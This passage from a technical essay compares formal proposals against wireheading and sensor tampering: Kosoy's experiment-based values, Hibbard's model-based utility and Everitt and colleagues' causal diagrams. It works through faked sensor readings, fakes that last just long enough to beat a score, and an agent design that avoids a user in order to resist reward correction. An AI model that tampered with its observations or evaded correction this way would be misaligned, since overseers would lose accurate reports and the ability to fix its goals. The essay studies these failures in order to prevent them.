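The punch removes the desire and leaves the evidence alone, so it is not quite a case of sensor tampering. It is closer to rewriting the scoring rule so that the agent no longer wants anything. A drug that made an empty stomach feel full would be a better match for COVER. On Russell's account, the drug would count as food if it calmed the animal.

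J. T. Whyte tried to repair the account in two papers. *Success Semantics* (1990) develops Frank Ramsey's idea that a belief is true under whatever condition would make actions based on it succeed. Someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge will go to the fridge, and the trip succeeds if there is beer there. Success means getting what one wants, so the theory also has to explain what one wants without using the idea of true belief. *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991) therefore adds a condition to Russell's. What fulfils a desire is what normally both ends it and reinforces the tendency to act in the way that brought this about. People who lose their appetite after a punch do not seek punches the next time they are hungry, so the punch no longer counts as fulfilling their desire to eat.

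Reinforcement rules out the punch but not more attractive fakes. The rats in the wireheading experiments kept pressing the lever, and an agent that learns from the report "full" will likewise become more inclined to use COVER after it works. Whyte's account has to exclude these cases with the word "normally". If "normally" means "usually", the account can't exclude tampering by an agent that tampers every day. The word could instead refer to the history that explains why the desire exists. Hunger exists because eating kept animals alive, and a drug that only produced a feeling of fullness would not have done that. But for the tank, a history in which water and the report "full" always occurred together would not settle which of them the agent wants.

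### Two meanings of "effects"

All these proposals define content by the effects of action, and they face a dilemma about what counts as an effect. If the effects are sensory, tampering can fake them. A picture can fake one sensor's report, and a program that controlled every sensor could fake them all. More tests make this harder, but they only add to the experiences the program has to supply.

Effects on physical things are much harder to fake than effects on sensor readings. A full water tank would put out a fire, which no picture of a tank would do. But the agent does not sense fire and water directly. It has to infer them, using a theory about what kinds of things exist and how they affect one another. Much of the goal's content then comes from that theory and not from action alone.

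Peirce's later writings suggest that he would accept the second option and deny that it was a defeat. *What Pragmatism Is* rejects the idea that philosophy can begin from raw sensations, because perceptions are already the product of thought, and denies that pragmaticism defines the "phenomenal equivalents" of words. In a 1907 formulation that Schmidt reproduces, experiences are the object of a conception rather than its meaning. Peirce also did not think that action alone could supply meaning, and wrote of its "utter inadequacy" as material for the idea of a conditional purpose. In his account, action instead constrains theory. If two theories of water would lead to the same results in every possible experiment, they do not differ in meaning.

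A Peircean could add that anyone can run the relevant experiments, not just one agent. Peirce described an experimental phenomenon as something that will happen to "everybody" who fulfils the conditions. GLUE permanently changes what one camera shows, but it does not change what a visitor with a dipstick would find. In his 1878 paper, Peirce even allowed that human perversity might cause everyone to accept a falsehood for as long as the human race lasts. The falsehood still would not be true, because for Peirce truth is what investigation would arrive at if people carried it far enough. On this view, a tampering agent has obstructed the inquiry, but the inquiry's result would still be that the tank is empty.

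This is a strong reply to COVER and GLUE, but it requires an artificial agent to have more than a camera. The agent's goal must take account of what somebody else would see on a dipstick, so its model has to represent dipsticks and other people. If its goal covers only its own actions and its own camera, "everybody" includes only one observer, whose evidence the agent controls.

The reply also doesn't help with a fake that no investigator could ever expose. Peirce's remarks about wine imply that it would not be a fake, and Lewis also thought the idea of a reality beyond all possible confirmation was meaningless. Someone who thinks a perfect simulation of a full tank still lacks water has to reject this part of pragmatism.

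## Values defined by what experiments would show

On Peirce's later view, a full tank is whatever would produce a certain column of test results. A designer can turn this into a goal by giving each possible column a score. Under two mild conditions, this is the same as choosing one experiment and scoring each situation by the average result the experiment would have there.

### Predictive states

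In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed describing a situation by its test results. A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations, such as DRAIN, "empty", FILL, "full". The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations in that order if the agent takes those actions. When the tank is full and the camera lens is clear, the prediction for this test is 0.9, because draining always works and filling works nine times in ten. When a picture is glued over the lens, the prediction is 0, because the camera never reports "empty".

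The usual alternative is a model with hidden states, called a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). In a POMDP, each action moves the world from one hidden state to another with certain probabilities and produces an observation, and the agent tracks the probability of each hidden state. Littman and colleagues proved that predictions can replace these probabilities. Every finite POMDP has a set of tests, no more numerous than its hidden states, whose predictions determine the prediction for every other test.

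One of their examples has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one position left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The agent observes a 1 if it resets when the system is already at that end, and a 0 otherwise. Straight after a reset, another reset is certain to produce a 1. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2 with more floats. Two predictions, neither of which refers to the five positions, are enough to keep track of all this: the probability of a 1 from resetting now, and the probability of a 1 from floating once and then resetting.

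Jaeger had developed predictive descriptions for systems without actions, and Rivest and Schapire had used tests with actions for systems without randomness. Littman and colleagues combined actions with randomness, but they studied only prediction and included no reward.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* adds the reward. Kosoy first builds the predictive states layer by layer:

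- At depth 0 there are no predictions, so there is only one state.
- At depth 1, a state gives the probability of each observation after each action.
- At depth $n+1$, a state gives the probability of each observation after each action, together with the depth-$n$ state that would follow that observation.

Deleting the last layer of a state at depth $n+1$ leaves a state at depth $n$. A complete predictive state is an infinite sequence of states, one for each depth, in which each state is the next one with its last layer deleted.

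The tank example shows why the deeper layers matter. A full tank behind a taped picture and an empty tank behind a glued one have the same state at depth 1, because the camera reports "full" after any single action in either case. They differ at depth 2, because WIPE followed by DRAIN produces "empty" only if the picture was taped.

Kosoy proves that two predictive states are equal if every policy would produce the same probabilities of histories from both. An agent could therefore distinguish any two different predictive states, at least statistically, by following some policy. Suppose a badly written program takes over the camera feed and shows a fake tank that fills eight times in ten, while the real tank fills nine times in ten. One attempt to fill the tank would reveal almost nothing, but the agent could drain and fill it 100 times and count the reports of "full" that follow FILL. The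 probability of 86 or more such reports is about 93 per cent for the real tank and about 8 per cent for the fake.

### Mixtures and lotteries

Right after FILL, before the agent has read the camera, the tank is full with probability 0.9 and empty with probability 0.1. The prediction for any test is then the weighted average of the predictions for a full tank and an empty one. Kosoy proves that this holds for whole policies too. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are predictive states and $\mu^\pi$ is the probability distribution over histories when an agent starts in $\mu$ and follows policy $\pi$, then

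$$\big(p\mu + (1-p)\nu\big)^{\pi} = p\,\mu^{\pi} + (1-p)\,\nu^{\pi}$$

A mixture of two predictive states is thus the same thing as a lottery between them. Standard decision theory values a lottery at the weighted average of its prizes, so Kosoy requires the score $R$ to satisfy

$$R\big(p\mu + (1-p)\nu\big) = p\,R(\mu) + (1-p)\,R(\nu)$$

Mathematicians call such a function *affine*. The requirement is stronger than it looks, because different lotteries can produce the same mixture. Take only the actions LOOK and DRAIN, and only one step. Each situation is then a pair of numbers, the probability of "full" after LOOK and the probability of "full" after DRAIN, so the possible situations form a square. Its corners are:

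| Situation | "Full" after LOOK | "Full" after DRAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Full tank, clear lens | 1 | 0 |
| Empty tank, clear lens | 0 | 0 |
| Glued picture | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty camera that reports "empty" after LOOK and "full" after DRAIN | 0 | 1 |

A fair coin toss between the empty tank and the glued picture gives one half for both numbers, as does one between the full tank and the faulty camera. No single action distinguishes the two lotteries, so they must have equal scores. If the full tank scores 1 while the empty tank and the glued picture both score 0, the faulty camera must score −1. On a scale from 0 to 1, therefore, no one-step experiment can give the full tank 1 and both the empty tank and the glued picture 0.

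Two steps are enough to remove this restriction. If the agent looks and then drains the tank, it gets both reports from the same tank. A coin toss between the full tank and the faulty camera produces "full" and then "empty" half the time, and the other lottery never does. The agent can combine the two tests only because looking leaves the water in the tank.

### A score is the average result of an experiment

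An experiment has two parts: a rule for acting, $\pi$, that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, and a rule $r$ that turns the resulting history $h$ into a number. Both the actions and the stopping time may depend on what the agent sees or on chance. Starting the experiment in state $\mu$ gives an average result of

$$R_{\pi r}(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu^{\pi}}\big[r(h)\big]$$

Theorem 1 of *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that if $r$ is bounded, the average result of any experiment is a continuous affine function of the predictive state in which it starts. Conversely, for every continuous affine score between 0 and 1, there is an experiment whose average result equals that score in every state. *Continuous* here means that a small change in the predictions changes the score only slightly, and a change that affects only the distant future counts as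 small.

The first half of the theorem applies to experiments that are certain to stop in every environment. Kosoy shows that for any small probability, there is a single number of steps that such an experiment exceeds with at most that probability, whatever the environment. Predictions about later steps therefore have almost no effect on the average result.

For the converse, Kosoy writes the score as an approximation that depends on a limited number of steps, plus a series of corrections that depend on more and more steps. An experiment of limited length can measure each correction. The agent picks one term of the series at random, with larger corrections more likely, runs the matching experiment, and scales up the result to make up for the terms it did not measure. On average this gives exactly the right score, but a single run can be far off. The proof allows results from −2 to 2 for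 a score between 0 and 1.

An experiment may toss a coin to decide which test to run. This lets the agent have a value that depends on two tests, even when running one would destroy what the other would examine.

Some natural goals fail the continuity condition. Suppose the designer wants a score of 1 only if the camera would report "full" however many times the agent looked. A camera that stops reporting "full" after a million looks is almost the same, in the sense that matters for continuity, as one that never stops, but its score would be 0. No experiment that is certain to stop can measure this score.

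The theorem also means that an action-grounded value still applies when the agent's model of the world changes. In any model that predicts observations, each state corresponds to a predictive state and so has a score. If the agent replaces a model containing water with one containing molecules, and the two models make the same predictions, the tank's score stays the same. A goal written in terms of the old model's "water" would have to be translated into the new model's terms.

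### Success behind a closed shutter

Since the score describes what an experiment *would* show, the agent can score well without seeing any evidence that it has. Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants paperclips. Clippy has a closed box of scrap metal, with levers on the outside that control mechanical arms for bending the metal. A few mice run about inside, causing damage. Noises from the box give only partial evidence of what is happening inside. Opening the shutter on the box's window would show the metal, but it also makes the arms thrash about and ruin whatever they have made. The levers don't work while the shutter is open.

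Clippy's experiment is to open the shutter and count the paperclips. If Clippy received credit only for paperclips it had seen, it would have to open the shutter, which wrecks them. With an action-grounded value, a closed box gets a high score if opening the shutter now would reveal many paperclips. Clippy therefore opens the shutter occasionally to learn which levers work, and keeps it closed most of the time to make and preserve paperclips.

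The box example does not show that the value resists tampering. If Clippy could bend the scrap into shapes that only looked like paperclips from the window, those shapes would score as well as real paperclips, because the experiment consists of looking through the window.

Work on *monitored Markov decision processes* studies agents in a similar position. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can press a button to switch on a monitor that shows its rewards, but it receives a penalty while the monitor is on. The agent has to use the monitor at first to learn where the reward is. After that, the best policy is to walk to the cell with the reward and leave the monitor off, which earns the reward without showing it to the agent. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares the monitor to a human supervisor who leaves the room. The task stays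 the same because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

That comparison resembles Kosoy's conditional, but the monitored framework takes rewards as basic. The environment produces a reward at every step, and *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) defines the agent's goal as the total of these rewards, whether or not the agent sees them. Some of the rewards may be impossible to observe, whereas Kosoy's scores include only what an experiment could estimate.

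Kosoy imposes this restriction so that the agent can learn what earns a high score. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold, but it does not know at first whether gold is heavier than silver, so it has to weigh some of them. Kosoy proves a guarantee for cases like this, where the agent always sees which state it is in but not what that state is worth. As the agent gives more weight to the distant future, its average loss compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start shrinks to zero. The guarantee is weaker when the experiments take longer, and it assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake.

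### Scoring the tank

The table below applies three experiments to the water tank. In each column, the tank starts empty with a clear lens, the agent takes the action named at the top, and the experiment would begin immediately afterwards. The bottom row gives the probability that the tank is actually full.

| What determines the score | FILL | COVER | GLUE | SIMULATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOK; score 1 for "full" | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
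| WIPE, LOOK; score 1 if LOOK gives "full" | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| WIPE, LOOK, DRAIN, LOOK; score 1 if the two looks give "full" and then "empty" | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The true state of the tank | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FILL scores 0.9 throughout because a full tank passes every experiment and an empty one fails them all. Wiping exposes COVER and draining exposes GLUE, but SIMULATE would pass any experiment that a full tank passes, no matter how long the experiment runs.

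The choice of experiment therefore decides what the agent does. An agent that uses the plain LOOK experiment accepts any of the three fakes. An agent that uses the longest experiment chooses SIMULATE if it can, and otherwise fills the tank. Basing a value on the results of actions does not prevent tampering by itself, because the LOOK experiment also defines such a value, and a strip of tape is enough to meet it.

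The agent prefers SIMULATE to FILL here only because SIMULATE is more reliable. Once the tank is really full, the agent gains nothing by switching to the simulation. If the simulation worked only eight times in ten, the agent would try to fill the tank instead. But designers cannot count on filling the tank being more reliable than simulating it.

### What a stricter experiment costs

The experiment that catches GLUE also penalises some tanks that are full. The next table scores four tanks with the same three experiments.

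| Tank | LOOK | WIPE, LOOK | WIPE, LOOK, DRAIN, LOOK | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, clear lens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full, taped picture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full, glued picture | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty, glued picture | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a picture is glued over the lens, a full tank scores 0 on the longest experiment, because the camera would still show "full" after the water had gone. Suppose the agent can hire one of two plumbers. The first fills the tank with probability 0.9 and leaves the lens clear. The second is certain to fill it but glues a picture over the lens. Someone who wanted water would hire the second, but an agent with this value would hire the first, because its value depends on the camera working as well as on the water.

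The two tanks behind glued pictures produce the same camera reports whatever the agent does, so no experiment with that camera can tell them apart. They have the same predictive state and must have the same score, so a designer can count both as successes or neither. Adding a scale would solve this particular problem. The limit comes from the agent's sensors and actions, so better equipment lets an action-grounded value make finer distinctions.

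Choosing an experiment is also hard because the ones in the table give the same results whenever nobody has tampered with anything. If a designer's model contains only full and empty tanks behind clear lenses, all three experiments score the full tank 1 and the empty tank 0, and their scores differ only in situations that the model leaves out.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* suggests a few ways to extend a score from a limited model to all predictive states. One is to choose the extension given by the shortest program that specifies an experiment and how to score it. For the tank this looks like a bad idea, because the simplest experiment that fits is LOOK, which COVER can fake. Kosoy offers these methods only as starting points for research. A later overview of Kosoy's research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), still lists the lack of a simple and natural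 way to specify such scores as a drawback of the approach.

### Goals that leave no trace in the predictions

The two glued tanks are an instance of a general problem. Baisero and Amato (2021) analyse it for finite POMDPs in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, where they ask when a reward that depends on the hidden state can be rewritten as one that depends on predictions. In the most extreme case, the agent gets the same observation whatever it does. It then has only one predictive state, so a reward that depends on predictions can never change for a given action, even if the hidden state does.

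Their main theorem gives the exact condition under which a reward can be written as a weighted sum of predictions. Each test has a list of its probabilities of success from each hidden state, and each action has a list of the rewards it earns in each hidden state. Predictions can represent the reward exactly if and only if every action's list is a weighted sum of the tests' lists. If two hidden states give the same probabilities on every test, any such sum has the same value for both, so predictions can't represent a reward that differs between them. Kosoy's theorem has a similar basis, since the average result of an experiment with a fixed maximum length is also a weighted sum of predictions for tests.

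Baisero and Amato illustrate the problem with an agent in a corridor of five cells. The agent earns a reward for picking up a load at one end if it isn't already carrying one, and another for putting the load down at the other end. It can see whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying a load. There are ten hidden states, two for each cell, depending on whether the agent is carrying a load. Carrying a load has no effect on what the agent would observe in future, so the predictive states merge the two hidden states for each cell.

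The closest reward that predictions can represent gives half a point at either end, whether or not the agent has a load. The best policy for the real task is to walk back and forth, while the best policy for this substitute reward is to go to one end and stay there. Over 1,000 runs of 100 steps each, walking back and forth earned an average real reward of 4.5, staying at one end earned 0.6, and moving at random earned 1.2. Under the substitute reward, staying at one end earned 9.1 and walking back and forth earned 2.6.

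The agent in the corridor can work out whether it has a load if it remembers which end it visited last. But its value cannot depend on the load, because the load makes no difference to any future observation. The agent that remembers choosing SIMULATE is in the same position. A score that also depended on the history could differ between cases with the same future observations.

This flaw affected 8 of the 63 test problems that Baisero and Amato examined, most of them from a standard collection. They could compute good policies for six of the eight, and in five of these the substitute reward led to a worse policy than the real reward did. Researchers designed these small problems for other purposes, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often real goals would have the same flaw. But the errors were large whenever they occurred, so a designer probably should not expect an approximate reward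 to be good enough.

One possible repair is to make the reward an extra observation, so that the agent predicts it along with everything else. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) points out that this assumes the agent still has access to its rewards when it acts. It would also give the agent another reading to fake. Baisero and Amato instead extend the predictions to include the rewards the agent would earn after each test, without letting the agent observe those rewards. Their extended states reproduced the real rewards exactly and led to the same policies. In this design, the distinction between a loaded and an unloaded agent comes from the reward function, so somebody has to define that function over the hidden states first. The extended states are useful for planning, but they no longer define the goal by what experiments would show.

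Kosoy regards the restriction as an advantage, because an agent cannot learn to pursue a difference that never affects its observations. But an action-grounded value cannot represent some ordinary goals, including, as Kosoy acknowledges, goals about what happens after the agent is destroyed.

### Fakes that last long enough

The program behind SIMULATE has to answer correctly forever, but an agent may need only a weaker one. The longest experiment in the table takes four steps, so a program that imitated a full tank for four steps and then crashed would still score 1.

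A designer could reply by making the length of the experiment unpredictable. Suppose the experiment continues with probability 0.9 after each step and gives a score of 0 if any report differs from what a full tank would produce. It has no maximum length, so it could in principle expose any fake that eventually fails. But the chance that it lasts beyond 44 steps is $0.9^{44}$, or just under 1 per cent, so a fake that passes the first 44 steps loses less than 0.01 in expected score.

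The same is true of every continuous score. To see why, let $\mu_n$ be the part of predictive state $\mu$ that covers the first $n$ steps. Kosoy defines a distance between complete states by choosing a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and setting

$$d_\lambda(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{n}\ \lambda^{n}\, d_{\mathrm{tv}}(\mu_n,\nu_n)$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{tv}}(\mu_n,\nu_n)$ is the most that any affine score between 0 and 1 can differ between the two states when it uses only the first $n$ steps, so it is at most 1. The factor $\lambda^n$ shrinks as $n$ grows, so differences that appear only after many steps get little weight. The $\sup$ is the largest of the resulting numbers, or the limit they approach if there is no largest.

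Now let $\mu$ be a full tank and $\nu$ a fake that gives the same predictions for $n$ steps. Every term up to the $n$th is zero, and no later term can exceed $\lambda^{n+1}$. If the score changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance, then

$$|R(\mu) - R(\nu)| \;\le\; L\, d_\lambda(\mu,\nu) \;\le\; L\,\lambda^{n+1}$$

Kosoy uses this bound to show that scores of this kind have experiments with a limited average length, but does not apply it to tampering. For the tank, the bound means that the agent can get arbitrarily close to a perfect score with a fake that lasts finitely many steps.

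Suppose the score is 1 for a full tank and 0 for an empty one, both with clear lenses. A single look distinguishes them, so they are exactly $\lambda$ apart, and $L$ must be at least $1/\lambda$. With $L$ at that minimum, a fake that survives $n$ steps loses at most $\lambda^n$. Keeping the loss below 0.01 requires 44 steps for $\lambda = 0.9$, as in the experiment of random length, and 459 for $\lambda = 0.99$. Some continuous scores do not obey a bound of this form for any $L$. Even for these, another of Kosoy's results shows that for any loss, however small, there is some number of steps after which a fake that survives loses no more than that, but it does not give the number.

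The fake has to stay convincing for longer than a reader might expect from these numbers, because the agent is scored at every step on what would happen from then on. A program that will crash at step 1,000 scores well at step 500 but badly at step 999. To keep its score high, the agent needs a fake that always has enough good steps left, so it may have to keep repairing or replacing the fake.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the alternative. Repeating FILL until the tank is full again earns the agent about 99.89 over 100 steps. Suppose an imperfect fake is available from the first step, and maintaining it loses no further reward. If the fake loses 0.01 at each step, it earns 99, which is worse than real water. If it loses only 0.001 at each step, it earns 99.9, which is very slightly better. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and the smallest possible $L$, a fake that always has 66 good steps left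 keeps the loss that low.

Over a longer period even this small loss adds up, so real water scores higher unless the agent can build a more durable fake. A designer can make tampering harder by choosing a score that depends on more distant predictions. But measuring such a score generally requires longer experiments, which weaken Kosoy's guarantee that the agent will learn what earns a high score.

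## Judging outcomes by the agent's own model of the world

An agent that has just run SIMULATE has good evidence that the tank is empty, because it remembers what it did and knows what the program does. An action-grounded value doesn't use this evidence, because it depends only on what later experiments would show. Bill Hibbard proposes a way to use it. The agent infers from its whole history what the world is probably like, and its utility function scores that model instead of the camera's reports.

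### Scoring a learned model

Hibbard splits the calculation of utility into two steps. The agent starts by looking for the program that best explains its history. Let $\rho(q)$ be the prior probability of a program $q$, with shorter programs more probable, and let $P(h \mid q)$ be the probability that $q$ would answer the actions in history $h$ with the observations in $h$. The agent's model is then

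$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

This program has internal variables, and one of them might represent the water in the tank. Because the program involves chance, many sequences $z$ of internal states could lie behind the same history. The agent therefore scores each sequence and averages the scores, weighted by probability:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, \lambda(h))\; u_{\lambda}(h, z)$$

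If $u_\lambda$ is 1 when the water variable is "full" and 0 otherwise, then $u(h)$ is the probability that the tank is full, given everything the agent has done and seen.

The designers have to write $u_\lambda$ before the agent has learned a model, so they can't name the variable they mean. They describe it instead, and an algorithm searches the learned model for a match. In Hibbard's example, $u_\lambda$ is 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the agent must find both John Smith and his health in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists but does not describe one.

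People seem to do something similar when they watch a film. They know the pictures on the screen are false, so they update their beliefs about the film's made-up world but not about the real one.

### An agent that could blind itself

Hibbard tests the idea in a world of three hidden bits, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step they change as follows, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match:

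$$s_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} \;\text{ with probability } 0.99, \text{ otherwise the opposite;} \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}; \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

The agent normally sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. Its action has four bits. One is a guess at $r$, and the agent scores 1 when the guess is right. The other three work as a delusion box. If the agent switches on $b$, it sees two bits of its own choosing in place of $s$ and $v$. The designers' description of the goal refers only to "the environment variable that is not observed".

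To pursue this goal, the agent has to discover that a third bit exists. With the box off, the two visible bits usually run through a cycle of seven pairs. Two bits have only four combinations, so they could not produce this cycle on their own. When the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been anyway, which is further evidence of a hidden state that keeps updating behind the box. Hibbard used a program to test 1,458 candidate sets of rules, and only the true rules, written in two equivalent ways, reproduced the cycle.

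An agent with a clear view always guesses correctly, because $r_t$ equals the value of $s$ that it has just seen. If it blinds itself, it has to predict that value from older observations, and its errors build up:

| Steps in a row without sight | Probability of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 0.72 |
| 700 | 0.50 |

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives 0.99 for the agent that keeps looking, but the rules imply 1. Either way, the agent leaves the box off, because switching it on makes its guesses worse and brings it no benefit. But one blind step lowers the score on a single guess by only a hundredth of a point, so any small benefit from blindness would outweigh the loss.

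In this world the agent never sees the bit it has to guess, so a fake observation wouldn't look like success. Hibbard's other example is closer to sensor tampering. A coin toss sets a visible bit every fourth step, the bit keeps its value in between, and the agent has to predict its next value. An agent that keeps watching is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, so it averages 0.875. An agent that overwrites its observations can only guess, so it averages 0.5.

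An agent that checked its predictions against its *observations* could write each prediction into the next observation and always appear to be right.

| What the agent's predictions have to match | Leaves its observations alone | Overwrites its observations |
|---|---|---|
| The bit it observes | 0.875 | 1 |
| The bit in its model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

### Why a fake report adds nothing

Hibbard explains these results by the agent's need for accurate estimates. That accounts for its motive to keep looking, but it leaves out why a fake has no attraction to begin with. The tank makes this easier to see. With a picture over the lens, the camera reports "full" whether or not there is any water, so by Bayes' rule

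$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{report, COVER}) = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{full, COVER})\;P(\text{full})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{COVER})} = \frac{1 \cdot P(\text{full})}{1} = P(\text{full})$$

The report doesn't change the agent's estimate, and that estimate is its score. More generally, if an agent averages the estimates it might hold after any observation, weighted by their probabilities, it gets its present estimate. So it can't expect to raise its estimate by choosing what to observe, only by changing the water. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* relies on a related fact. Kosoy replaces a hidden reward with the agent's expectation of it given the history, which leaves each policy's expected total reward unchanged.

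Looking is valuable only if it improves later decisions. When a picture covers the lens, one FILL raises the agent's estimated probability that the tank is full from 0 to 0.9. With a clear lens, the estimate rises to 1 nine times in ten and stays at 0 otherwise, so the average is also 0.9. The clear lens helps only by showing the agent when it needs to fill the tank again. That helps little here, because three FILLs with the lens covered raise the estimate to 0.999.

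This explains Hibbard's caveat about deterministic worlds. In such a world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it places no extra value on its observations. It would have no motive to cover the lens or to keep it clear. In the 2015 book, Hibbard answers that the universe is fundamentally random and that no agent will predict it perfectly.

That answer overlooks that the one variable the agent cares about may be predictable even if the universe as a whole is not. Once a sealed tank is full and nothing can drain it, further reports about the water are useless to the agent. It might then let the camera's lens get dirty, or use the camera for something else, even though people in the next room still rely on the picture.

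### Why the agent's actions have to count

Hibbard argues that the utility function must depend on actions as well as observations. The agent learns its model from both, and without a record of its actions it could not account for having blinded itself.

Suppose that in the world of three bits, the utility function inferred $r$ from the last displayed value of $s$ and ignored the box. The agent could then switch on $b$, display a 1 forever and guess 1 forever. It would score perfectly, because the observations don't distinguish a bit that the agent typed in from one that it saw. When the history includes $b$, the model treats the displayed bit as uninformative, so this strategy fails.

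Dewey's observation-utility agent also takes actions into account, but its designers may have to specify which actions count as faults. Hibbard's agent uses its model to infer what each action did, so an agent that covers the lens, wipes it and then fills the tank still gets full credit. It can also allow for a visitor who tapes up a picture, as long as its model assigns some probability to visitors and it sees evidence of one, such as a report of "full" straight after DRAIN.

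### Ruling out a motive with a diagram

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove anything about a broad class of agents. Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to look for more general conditions. In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, circles represent other facts about the world, and diamonds represent the quantities the agent tries to maximize. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a square means the agent has the information at the arrow's start when it decides.

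Two rules let a reader exclude motives just by following the arrows:

- An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a diamond.
- If every path from the thing to a diamond passes through the agent's own later decisions, the only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

If the diagram is correct, a missing path rules out the motive, however capable the agent is. But the presence of a path doesn't prove that the motive exists. For example, an agent that already gets the maximum reward in every state has no reason to rewrite its reward function, even though the diagram contains a path through it.

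For an agent that wants reports of "full", one path runs from COVER through the lens and the report to the reward. If the reward depended directly on the water, the report would affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions. The agent might then want a clearer lens but would have no motive to fake the report. But no designer can connect a reward directly to the water, because a program has to compute the reward from some input.

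### Protecting the scoring rule

The same method explains why current-RF optimization removes the incentive to adopt a laxer reward function. An agent deciding at time $k$ scores a future state $S_t$ with its present rule $\Theta_k$ instead of $\Theta_t$, the rule that will be in force at time $t$:

$$R(S_t;\,\Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad R(S_t;\,\Theta_k)$$

The rule $\Theta_k$ is already in place when the agent decides, so no path leads from the decision to it.

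Planning is more complicated if the rule may change later, because the agent will then act on the new rule. Everitt and colleagues compare two ways of handling this in a version of their grid that includes a user. The initial rule wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and the agent gets the correct rule if it steps on the user's tile.

| Agent | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Changes the rule to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
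| Uses its current rule and plans for the effects of a later change | Avoids the user, keeps the wrong rule and collects rocks |
| Uses its current rule and plans as if the rule will never change | Makes no effort to avoid the user, gets the correction and collects diamonds |

Both current-RF designs remove the agent's incentive to make its reward function more generous, but the design that plans for changes to that function resists correction. The results also depend on assumptions about the reward function, including that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, the agent might change it to persuade them to cooperate.

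None of this protects the camera from tampering. When the agent can't see the state, its rule has to score observations, so COVER can still affect the reward through the lens and the report.

An agent that shares a camera with the reward function has a little less reason to tamper with the camera, because faking the images also deprives the agent of information it uses to make decisions. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can tamper with that one and still see clearly through its own.

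### Rewarding a history or a belief

One of the two remedies Everitt and colleagues offer for input tampering is a reward that depends on the whole history. They argue that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward that avoids the tampering problem. The history shows every action the agent took and everything it had seen before each one, so the reward function can reward the agent only if it has followed the policy exactly.

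For the tank, the policy could be to repeat FILL until the camera reports "full" and then to LOOK forever. An agent that uses COVER departs from this policy and loses its reward. But the rule is only as good as the policy. If a visitor has already taped up a picture, the camera reports "full" after the first FILL whether or not the tank was filled, so one time in ten the agent earns full reward for an empty tank.

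Their other remedy generalises Hibbard's idea by making reward a function of the agent's belief state, so observations matter only because they inform the agent's beliefs about the world. This raises a new problem, because different models can store the same belief in different ways. One might represent 90 per cent confidence that the tank is full as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from one model to the other and kept its reward function, it would start working towards an empty tank.

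An agent that plans for changes to its predictive model may have a reason to preserve the current one, even when a better one is available. Or it could accept the new model and adjust its reward function to match. An agent that plans as if its model will never change has no reason to influence the model, provided that its reward function is fixed and the model has no direct effect on the world. This removes tampering with the agent's own beliefs, but it doesn't ensure that the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might seek out belief states that the function misinterprets.

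How the reward depends on belief also matters. One suggestion is to give reward only when the task is clearly complete, which would encourage the agent to gather evidence. A badly chosen threshold has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent gets 1 if it is at least 90 per cent sure that the tank is full, and 0 otherwise. The tank is empty and a picture is taped over the lens. If the agent uses FILL straight away, it becomes exactly 90 per cent sure and is certain to get 1. If it wipes the lens first, it might see FILL fail, and the expected reward falls to 0.9, so it leaves the picture in place. Hibbard's average gives 0.9 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to avoid bad news.

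### Fake diamonds that come off again

Everitt and colleagues apply belief-based rewards to the grid in which the agent can tape fake diamonds to its view. An agent rewarded for the diamonds it believes are there, rather than the diamonds in the image it sees, can do the task properly, but only because the grid meets several conditions.

The observations start out accurate, so the agent can learn where the real diamonds are. The tampering is also reversible, because an attempt to add a fifth fake removes the other four and clears the agent's view. The positions of the real diamonds can therefore affect what the agent sees later, so tracking them helps a model trained to predict observations, even while fakes cover the view. If no possible observation depended on the real diamonds, training for prediction would not favor representing them.

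In the tank example, only COVER meets all these conditions:

| Condition | COVER | GLUE | SIMULATE |
|---|---|---|---|
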